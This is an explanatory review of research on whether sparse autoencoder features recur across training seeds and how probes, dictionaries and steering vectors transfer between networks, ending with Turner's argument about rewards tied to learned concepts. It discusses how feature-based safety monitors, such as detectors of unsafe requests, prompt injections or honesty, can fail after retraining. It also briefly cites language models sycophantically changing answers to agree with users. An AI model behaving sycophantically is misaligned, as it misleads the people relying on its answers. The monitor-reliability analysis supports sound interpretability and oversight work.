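In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

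The researchers paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the feature directions in the decoder and once on the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

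A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is far above chance. In a 768-dimensional layer like this one, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

Among nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One feature without a close counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

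*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported a more reassuring result, that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries of a different type. In their own tests, overlap fell when they made dictionaries wider or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training.

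### Reappearance probability

When a feature is missing from a second dictionary, it may be missing from most others too, or only from that one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, separated these cases by training 96 dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active on any token, and only the starting weights differed. For each feature i in one dictionary, the researchers estimated a reappearance probability:

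p̂ᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a feature at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / 95.

A feature counted as stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the 95 other dictionaries (91 or more), and unstable if it had a match in at most 5% (four or fewer). On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many features recurred in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

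The researchers then compared several types of dictionary. The basic type uses ReLU and a penalty on total activity. TopK keeps only the k most active features on each token, and BatchTopK applies that limit as an average across a batch of tokens. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Dictionary type | Active features per token | Variance explained (%) | Unstable features (%) | Stable features (%) |
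|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ReLU | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.7 | 52.3 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 3.8 | 60.2 |

The basic ReLU dictionary was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. More stable dictionaries weren't always less accurate, though. The JumpReLU dictionary explained as much variance as the TopK dictionary with 80 active features and had about a third as many unstable features.

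The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports 8.0 percent of features as unstable and 44.7 percent as stable for what appears to be the same TopK setting with 64 active features. Results also varied widely between layers and models. With dictionaries of 16,384 features, 21.9 percent were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 0.5 percent at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B.

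Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more training, the unstable share of features fell at first and then leveled off at around 8 percent, although the stable share kept rising slowly.

They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features in that model collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, so the recurring features in the trained model mostly reflect something it learned. Automated descriptions of features could score well even on the untrained network, so a convincing description is weak evidence that a feature will recur.

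### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the dictionary's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Because stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18 percent, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, while removing the stable ones degraded both much more.

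Unstable features were also more likely to detect fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable features more often detected phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics, such as words that express uncertainty. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the automated descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 percent of those of stable features. This is mildly encouraging for someone looking for a concept like honesty, although the difference holds only on average.

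### The same space with different axes

A feature can also fail to reappear because the second dictionary describes the same activity with different directions. Suppose three features in one dictionary point along the axes of a three-dimensional space. A second dictionary covers the same space with three features whose directions, in the first dictionary's coordinates, are

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

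These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they are a rotated set of axes. The highest cosine between a feature in one dictionary and a feature in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so no features count as shared under the 0.7 rule, even though the two dictionaries span the same space. A linear probe could recover the first dictionary's first feature by adding 2/3 of the second dictionary's first feature, −1/3 of its second and 2/3 of its third.

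Sparsity can favor one such dictionary over another. If the first dictionary's features usually occur one at a time, it needs one active entry where the second needs three. Most dictionaries also don't allow negative entries, so they couldn't use the −1/3. Training would then favor the first set of axes. This kind of instability should arise mainly where the data don't clearly favor one set.

Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds found the 80 generic features almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

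In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features captured a second dictionary's unstable features nearly as well as the first dictionary's. But by the researchers' measure of effective dimension, this shared region takes up roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. Cutting the search down to a region that large doesn't help much in finding a particular feature. The researchers also say that the shared region may not explain every unstable feature.

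### The case that consistency is attainable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the conclusion that dictionaries are inherently inconsistent. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and choose training settings that improve it. Their score is the average cosine between matched features:

(1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|,

where aᵢ and b_π(i) are matched directions of length 1 and π is the best one-to-one pairing. For TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, they reached about 0.80 after choosing the settings that gave the highest score.

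This figure is an average cosine, not the share of features that matched. If three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.26, the average would also be 0.80, though a quarter of the features would have no real counterpart. In one comparison between two runs, about 83 percent of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The result is therefore compatible with that of Paulo and Belrose, who used a stricter rule, wider dictionaries and a different part of the model.

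Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think features can recur across seeds, based on the spark condition. A dictionary A meets this condition at sparsity k if two codes f and f′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation vector (Af = Af′) only when f = f′. If two dictionaries both meet the condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of inputs using k active features per input, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features.

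Real dictionaries don't meet these assumptions. They don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the theorem relies on k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ examples. The theorem shows that sparsity can in principle determine a unique dictionary, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will find it.

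Artificial data with known features show why dictionaries trained in practice can differ between runs. When a dictionary had as many entries as there were true features, TopK recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Dictionaries with twice as many entries still matched the true features well, at 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. With spare entries, several directions can represent the same feature equally well, and different runs learn different ones.

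Features that activate often also recur more reliably across seeds. In Pythia-160M, features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average matched cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. A monitor for something rare, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, may therefore depend on a less reproducible feature.

Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent across seeds than basic ReLU dictionaries, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency, but it is unclear whether this explains the whole difference.

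### Matching directions but different behavior

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even if a dictionary's directions are perfectly stable, its codes (the feature activations for each input) can still differ. Their TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between matched features, but the number of features active in both dictionaries was only 40% of the number active in either. With 40 active features in each dictionary, that means about 23 match. A monitor that checks whether a particular feature is active could therefore flag different inputs after someone retrains the dictionary.

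The researchers also proved that both directions and codes become nearly unique when reconstruction error is low, features that are active together overlap little, and features combine in enough different ways. They then changed the dictionaries to meet these conditions more closely. Allowing negative entries raised the agreement in active features on Pythia-160M from 0.40 to 0.63, but adding a penalty on overlap reduced it to 0.53. A more powerful encoder achieved almost perfect agreement on artificial data but lowered agreement on Pythia-160M to 0.38.

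In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features have similar effects on a model's output. Li removed a feature from one layer of an image model and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the matching feature from another dictionary. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

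At the layer where Li made the edits, the mismatch between two features is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ measures how well their activity agrees across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Requiring this to be at most 0.25 correctly predicted the result for at least 98.7 percent of pairs on the first set of test images. If the two features are equally strong (r = 1), cρ must be at least 0.875. A pair with a cosine of exactly 0.7 would miss this limit even if its activity agreed perfectly. The usual matching rule is therefore too lenient for someone who wants to replace one feature with the other.

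### Training choices that affect stability

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Under a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's, the share of features that recurred, among those still in use, rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also eliminated about 90 percent of the features. One dictionary kept 1,699 of its 16,384, so 35 percent is about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they did not test smaller dictionaries without the penalty.

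Results can differ widely even on the same layer of the same model. In Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalized dictionaries, fewer than 10 percent of features had a match above 0.7. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that about 64 percent of features had a match in both of two other dictionaries. The two groups used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training settings, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

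Lim and colleagues also asked whether a single dictionary can be used to predict which of its features will recur. The best predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Ranking by crowding placed a stable feature above an unstable one about 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for ranking by how often a feature is active.

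The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different axes. They checked whether features in crowded regions were just matching whatever lay nearby. The matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-closest candidates were almost unrelated. This is evidence that a shared space alone does not explain all the matches in crowded regions.

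Lim and colleagues trained all their dictionaries on the data in the same order, which probably made them easier to match. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared two dictionaries that had the same starting weights but were trained on the data in different orders. By the end of training, only 30 percent of their features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9. With different starting weights, about 20 percent did, and that share rose with longer training.

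The amount of training data affects feature matching more than reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, strict matches rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the full-data result with much less data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's features are reproducible.

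Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from separately trained dictionaries, removed near duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations about as well.

### The effect of dictionary size

Very small dictionaries are highly consistent across seeds. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a dictionary of 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types, and trained it from five seeds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compared pairs of larger dictionaries for a model that converts text into vectors. Both groups used a cosine threshold of 0.7.

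| Study | Features in each dictionary | Features matched across seeds (%) | Number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 93.3 | 14 |
| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | 512 | 91.8 | 470 |
| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | 4,096 | 87.0 | 3,564 |
| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | 32,768 | 54.5 | 17,856 |

As dictionaries get larger, the percentage of features that match across seeds falls, but the number of matches grows. Nearly half the features in the largest dictionaries have no match, but there are still more than four times as many matched features as a 4,096-feature dictionary contains in total. The largest dictionaries also allowed 64 active features per input instead of 32, which may explain part of the drop in percentage.

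Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain this pattern by supposing that a network has a fixed set of basic, or atomic, features. In their theory, a small dictionary finds the most common ones and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. They prove that, under idealized conditions, any other dictionary that describes the same activations exactly with fewer features must sometimes have at least twice as many active at once.

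The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will keep the features of smaller ones. In two text models, about 70 percent of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, while principal components fitted to the same collections typically shared about 1 percent. These results support a common core of features, but leave open whether the rarer, less stable features are also atomic.

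The effect of dictionary size also varies between models. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, the share of stable features at layer 7 of GPT-2 barely changed as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of unstable features rose from 6.2 to 46.8 percent over the same range.

### Dictionaries trained on different networks

To learn whether networks share features, researchers have to compare dictionaries from different networks. They can pair features that are active on the same inputs, or rotate one network's activations into the other's coordinates and then calculate cosines between feature directions. The rotation is needed because the networks generally lack shared coordinates.

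*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired features by their activity. Lim and colleagues summarize its main finding as that similar feature spaces recur across language models, especially in the middle layers. The paper also compared two dictionaries trained on the same network, Pythia-70M. Their average similarity for corresponding layers was only 0.376, on a measure where a dictionary compared with itself scores 1. A modest score between two networks could therefore come largely from differences between the dictionaries.

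To separate the effect of the dictionary seed from that of the network seed, researchers would need to train several dictionaries on each of several networks that differ only in their seeds. Suppose dictionaries for the same network shared 42 percent of their features, and dictionaries for different networks shared 35 percent under the same matching rule. The network seed would then add only 7 percentage points to the disagreement caused by the dictionary seed.

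Another approach is to train one dictionary on several networks at once. A crosscoder gives two networks a common sparse code f but separate decoders:

x̂_A = W_A f and x̂_B = W_B f.

Each entry in the code has one direction in network A and another in network B, so the dictionary matches the features as it learns them. If an entry's direction is long in A and almost zero in B, the feature is mostly specific to A. Venhoff and colleagues note that researchers have used crosscoders to look for features a model acquires during further training as a chatbot. Universal sparse autoencoders extend the common code to several vision models.

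As Li points out, joint training aligns the concepts by construction, so a common code doesn't prove that the networks had the same features to begin with. Training limits how many entries can be active, which favors using one entry for two related features even if they differ somewhat. Like an alignment map, a joint dictionary also depends on the finished networks, so it can't supply the weights of a reward before training begins.

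## Translating one network's features into another's

An engineer who has a probe, dictionary, or steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior) for one trained network can try to convert it for another instead of starting again. Neuroscientists were already doing something similar with brains in 2011, and most of the methods for networks resemble theirs.

### Rotating brains into a common space

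In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) used fMRI to scan 21 people watching the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. From each person they took 1,000 voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures separately. The voxels were in ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognize faces, animals and objects. At each of 2,205 moments in the film, the measurements from a person's voxels formed a list of values much like an activation vector.

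Voxels in the same position can respond to different things in different people, but everyone saw the same scenes in the same order. Hyperalignment uses this shared timeline:

1. Rotate the second person's responses (reflections are allowed) so that they come as close as possible to the first person's at matching moments.
2. Average the two, rotate the third person's responses toward the average, and continue through the group.
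3. Rotate everyone's responses toward the average from the first round, then calculate a new average.
4. Rotate each person's responses toward this final average and save the rotation.

The researchers then tested whether a classifier trained on other people's rotated responses could identify what the remaining person was looking at. For comparison, they aligned the brains by anatomy alone and, where possible, trained classifiers on the person's own responses.

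| What the classifier had to identify | Chance (%) | Aligned by anatomy (%) | Hyperaligned (%) | Trained on the same person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-second segment of the film | under 1 | 32.0 | 70.6 | – |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 14.3 | 44.6 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| One of six animal species | 16.7 | 37.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |

The researchers fitted the rotations on one half of the film and tested them on segments from the other half. They reused the film rotations for the pictures, in separate experiments with 10 and 11 of the same people. Classifiers trained on other people's brain data did about as well as those trained on the person's own, although the classifiers trained on others had data from several people to learn from.

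Rotations fitted on the still pictures worked for those pictures but not for the film. Responses to a few categories of picture vary in only a few of the possible ways, so the rotation is unreliable for everything else. The film was varied enough to avoid this. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* applies the same procedure across the whole cortex with a nature documentary. Haxby and colleagues reported in their 2020 review that hyperalignment can improve accuracy more than tenfold in small patches of cortex, where anatomical alignment barely works.

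### Fitting a rotation between networks

The step that hyperalignment repeats is Procrustes fitting, which has an exact solution. As before, let X and Y be the two networks' activation tables, with each column's average subtracted. We want the rotation R that brings XR as close as possible to Y. The squared error is

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best rotation makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ has only nonnegative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then equals tr(VᵀRᵀUΣ). No diagonal entry of a rotation can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when VᵀRᵀU is the identity matrix, which gives

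R = UVᵀ.

In the earlier example, network A gives four inputs the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and network B gives them (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Here XᵀY has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so R has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A probe with weights w in A has weights Rᵀw in B. A probe that reads the first unit in A has weights (1, 0), which become (0, 1) in B. It then reads B's second unit, which has the same values on the four inputs as A's first unit.

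The chosen inputs constrain the fit only along directions in which their activations vary. With 600 inputs, the centered activations span at most 599 dimensions, even in a layer of 4,096 units. If none of the inputs involves honesty, the rotation may map one network's honesty direction to the wrong direction in the other.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. An engineer runs an input through the lower layers of network A, then through a small layer called the stitch, and into the upper layers of network B. Both networks stay frozen while the stitch is trained. According to *Model Stitching*, Lenc and Vedaldi proposed the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak later used it to compare networks with the same design but different seeds or training.

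Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together smaller and larger language models from the same family. They trained each stitch, a linear map plus a constant shift, to reproduce the second model's activations. GPT2-small had a loss of 3.07 on its own and GPT2-medium had 2.77. When the lower half of the small model fed the upper half of the medium one, the loss was 3.08, about the same as the small model's. This was the best result, and the equivalent combinations of Pythia and Gemma models did worse than either original.

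Even a stitch that works well can be misleading. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data. They could even stitch clustered random noise into image classifiers. For example, suppose the noise has ten clusters, one for each digit. The stitch can send each cluster to a region that the upper layers already treat as that digit. The combined network then gives the right answers, even though the noise contains no information about the shapes of digits.

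The main reply accepts the result but attributes it to the way the stitch is usually trained. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training the stitch to produce correct labels, or to copy the second network's outputs, can be too forgiving, because the stitch may exploit quirks in how the upper layers process their inputs. Matching activations directly at the stitch can be too strict, because it penalizes differences that would have no effect on later layers. The paper proposes training the stitched network to reproduce the second network's activations from the stitch up to the next-to-last layer. It also proposes invariance-aware stitching, which accounts for the input changes that each network is insensitive to.

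Another safeguard is to stitch from an untrained network, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests as a way to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. The paper also proves that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity CKA measures, can bound the error of a stitched model. But a low error on one task wouldn't show that the stitch preserves a feature the task doesn't need. Someone moving an honesty probe to a new network would have to test the probe itself on labeled examples in that network.

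### Describing inputs by their distance from anchors

Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations, in which an engineer chooses a set of anchor inputs and describes every other input by the cosine between its activation vector and each anchor's. This method doesn't require fitting a map between networks.

Suppose network A gives two anchors the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), and gives a new input the vector (3, 4). The input's cosines with the anchors are 3/5 and 8/10, so its code is (0.6, 0.8). If network B has the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, its anchors are (0, 1) and (−2, 0), and the input is (−4, 3). The input's code is still (0.6, 0.8), although the first unit's value has changed from 3 to −4. A probe fitted on codes from network A therefore works on codes from network B without adjustment.

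Stretching the activations changes the code. If the first unit's values triple instead, the code becomes (0.91, 0.41). The code also depends on where the activations are centered. Alpman and Altun (2026) found this in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* when they moved probes between language models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On an unfamiliar set of prompt injections (texts written to hijack a model's instructions), basic relative representations scored 0.43. Subtracting the average activation raised this to 0.61. Procrustes fitting reached 0.85, compared with 0.95 for a probe trained on the target model.

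### Translating without matching inputs

All of these methods need both networks to process some of the same inputs, but vec2vec, a 2025 method for translating between models that convert text into vectors, does not. It trains translators to produce vectors that are hard to distinguish from the second model's own, and to return approximately the original vector when translating there and back.

An unpaired method can work if the cloud of vectors has an irregular shape that fits the other cloud in only one way. In the Procrustes example, the vectors from networks A and B occupy exactly the same four positions, so an unpaired method could leave every vector where it is and find a perfect fit, even though it matched every input to the wrong one. Real activations are much less symmetric, but two features with similar statistics could still be hard to tell apart.

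### McCann's rotation study

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) asked whether a rotation is enough to move a dictionary between networks trained from different seeds. The study used nine copies of Pythia-70m and a set of transformers with 104,000 weights each that track nested brackets. The main group of bracket networks shared frozen input and output weights, but a second group without shared weights gave similar results.

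McCann trained a dictionary on one copy of a network and applied it to the residual stream of another. The score was explained variance, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. In the bracket networks, the transferred dictionary scored below 0 at every internal site. A single rotation of the activations raised the score to between 0.976 and 0.990, within 0.025 of the dictionary's score on the network it was trained on. In Pythia-70m, average scores ranged across sites from −2.11 to 0.75 before rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 afterward.

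These recoveries don't establish that individual features match, because a rotation could score highly by matching only the overall spread of the activations. In the bracket networks, the dictionary also scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

McCann also tested whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from almost 0 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterward, depending on the site. Between 15 and 51 percent of features then had a correlation above 0.5. A monitor that relies on one dictionary feature could easily fail when the dictionary is moved to another network, even if the dictionary as a whole reconstructs that network's activations well.

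#### How random the rotations are

McCann concludes that the rotations between seeds are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. Part of the evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which would be 0 if the networks had shared coordinates. In a layer with d units,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

For d = 512, a trace of 0 gives a distance of 32.00, and the average distance in Pythia-70m was 31.99. If 10 of the 512 directions had stayed in place while the rest contributed nothing to the trace, the distance would have been about 31.69. The measured average is good evidence that the copies shared almost no coordinates overall, and it agrees with the large rotations that Theus and colleagues found.

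The distance is weaker evidence that the rotations are random. McCann also compared the angles of their eigenvalues with those of random rotations and found no difference. But a reordering that moved all 512 units around in one long cycle would have nearly the same distance as a random rotation, and its angles would also be evenly spread. McCann ruled out simple reorderings with a separate test, but other structured rotations could pass all three tests. A fixed readout fails whether or not the rotations are random.

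#### The puzzling decoder match

Before any rotation, at least 98 percent of the dictionary features in the later layers of the bracket networks had a match in another copy with a cosine above 0.5. In Pythia-70m's intermediate layers the figure was at least 99 percent, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. These results are hard to reconcile with randomly rotated features, because the best match among 4,096 random directions in a 512-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. The share of matched features is also much higher than the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found between two dictionaries for the same layer of Llama, although they used a stricter rule for counting matches.

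A shared dictionary seed could explain the match. If every dictionary started with the same random directions and training moved most of them only a little, the directions would still match, whatever the networks had learned. McCann doesn't report the dictionary seeds, so this remains a guess. Training the dictionaries from different seeds would test it, as would rotating one network's feature directions before comparing them. Rotation should improve the match if the features are really the same, and destroy it if the match is left over from the dictionaries' starting weights.

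#### What happened to the steering vectors

The paper's abstract says that a rotation also transfers steering vectors, but the reported experiments apply them to other copies without rotating them. In the bracket networks, one vector worked about equally well in the other copies, apparently because the shared output weights fixed its direction. Another needed about four times the strength, and a third reduced accuracy in the other copies at a strength that had no effect in its own copy.

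In Pythia-70m, McCann tested steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. All three changed the outputs of copies trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the copy they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured only how much the outputs changed, not whether positive text became negative. A random rotation would usually leave a vector nearly at right angles to its original direction, not reverse it. McCann's summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists better steering after rotation as an untested prediction.

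McCann also compared an early version of one Pythia-70m copy, after 3,000 training steps, with the finished version after 143,000. A dictionary moved between the two scored −0.86 in the middle of the network, but 0.73 after a rotation. So a network's coordinates can change greatly within a single training run, though McCann tested only one pair of versions at one layer. McCann, the paper's only author, has released the code and asked others to repeat the study on larger models.

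### Moving probes between language models

Recent experiments with larger models transferred probes for broad concepts, with better results. Alpman and Altun used six language models from four families, which differ in design and training data. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences, then used it to convert probes from one model to the other. The simplest probes, whose weights are the difference between the two classes' average activation vectors, transferred best.

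| What the probe detects | AUROC, fitted on the target model | AUROC, transferred | Labeled target examples needed to match the transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 0.98 | 0.97 | 4 or fewer |
| Hard math problems | 0.79 | 0.78 | 57 |
| True statements | 0.87 | 0.82 | 21 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 | – |

The last column suggests that transfer saves little work if labeled examples are available. A few dozen are enough to train a new probe that works equally well, and Alpman and Altun recommend training one when possible. Transfer is mainly useful when the original examples have been deleted or can't be shared.

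The sycophancy probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Models often differed in which prompts led them to do this, so the correct label for a prompt depended on the model. Even a perfect translation of the probe's direction couldn't have removed these differences in labels. An honesty probe could have the same problem if it is meant to detect whether the model is being honest rather than whether a statement is true.

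More flexible maps fitted the 600 sentences better than a rotation did, but the probes they converted worked less well. Alpman and Altun attribute this to the flexible maps shrinking some directions more than others, which distorted the probes. As in the brain experiments, varied inputs gave a more useful map. Using sentences from four subject areas instead of one raised the AUROC on the unfamiliar prompt injections by 0.10.

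Researchers also have to decide which layers to connect. Alpman and Altun mainly used a layer 60 percent of the way through each model, while Chen and colleagues chose the pair of layers with the highest SVCCA score. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses a learned map that can link several layers in one model to several in the other.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) also reports that a linear map between separately trained models largely preserved a classifier's accuracy. But that map was fitted using the classification task, so it may have learned part of the task itself, as a stitch can. Alpman and Altun's maps are stronger evidence because they were fitted without the probes' labels.

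### Moving steering vectors

Steering vectors seem harder to transfer between networks than probes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families. They fitted linear maps between the models in both directions on 12,800 neutral texts.

Probes and steering vectors need different conversions because a probe reads activations, while a steering vector changes them. If the matrix M converts network A's activations into network B's and N converts B's into A's, then a steering vector v becomes Mv, but a probe w becomes Nᵀw. These rules give the same result if the map is a rotation, but differ if it stretches the space. Suppose B is a copy of A with the first unit's values tripled. The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (3, 1), while the probe weights (1, 1) become (1/3, 1),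 and the cosine between them is only 0.6.

Probes moved into a target model kept between 81 and 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of that model's own probes. Moved steering vectors kept between 44 and 93 percent of the effect of the target's own vectors, and they lost more than the corresponding probes in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this difference arises because AUROC can't exceed 1 and most of the probes were already close to it. On a scale without this ceiling, moved probes kept 65 to 79 percent and still did better than steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker note that their maps fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral texts, which may account for some of the loss in steering.

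Chen and colleagues took vectors that make a small Gemma model respond in another language and moved them to a larger Gemma model. The results were similarly uneven, with the vectors working well for some languages and poorly for others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits the rotation on vectors for concepts that both models represent, instead of on their activations for shared sentences. The rotation then carried over steering vectors for concepts left out of the fit. This method requires having already located many concepts in both models.

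### What each method requires

| Method | Inputs for the two networks | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes or another linear map | The same inputs, usually without labels | A readout, dictionary or steering vector that works in one network |
| Stitching | Inputs for training the stitch, with labels or the second network's own outputs or activations | Upper layers that already use the feature |
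| Relative representations | The same anchors | A readout fitted on the first network's codes |
| Unpaired translation | Similar inputs, which need not match | An existing readout, and activations with a distinctive overall shape |

All of these methods also need activations from a second network that has already learned the feature, so they can't be used in a reward written before training. But a developer who has a working probe for one finished model can transfer it to the next using a few hundred varied sentences.

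## How a probe or reward circuit can find a feature it did not place

An engineer can move a working probe from one network to another only after someone has found the feature in one of them. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that evolution faced the same problem of finding features in the human brain and mostly didn't solve it.

### Turner's argument

Suppose a developer wants an AI to value trees. Turner concluded that the developer probably can't write code in advance that reads the AI's internal state and counts the trees it believes exist. The trained AI will probably have a concept of a tree, but before training, nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

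Turner applied the same reasoning to the fear of death. The concept of death probably forms in the cortex, which he assumed starts with random connections and learns from experience. If so, the genome can't specify which neurons will represent death, so it can't wire them to a fear response. Turner thought the same was true of thinking about one's family or suspecting a scam. Simple sensory signals are different because the cells that carry them out of the eye are in predictable places. The genome could connect those cells to a crude detector for cute faces, and that detector to a reward.

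Turner accepted that genes shape adult concepts indirectly, much as a developer shapes a network by choosing its design and data. He denied only that the genome can build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise. He argued that at least one of these statements must be true:

- Developers can overcome the problem, and the genome did.
- The genome overcame it in a way that developers can't copy.
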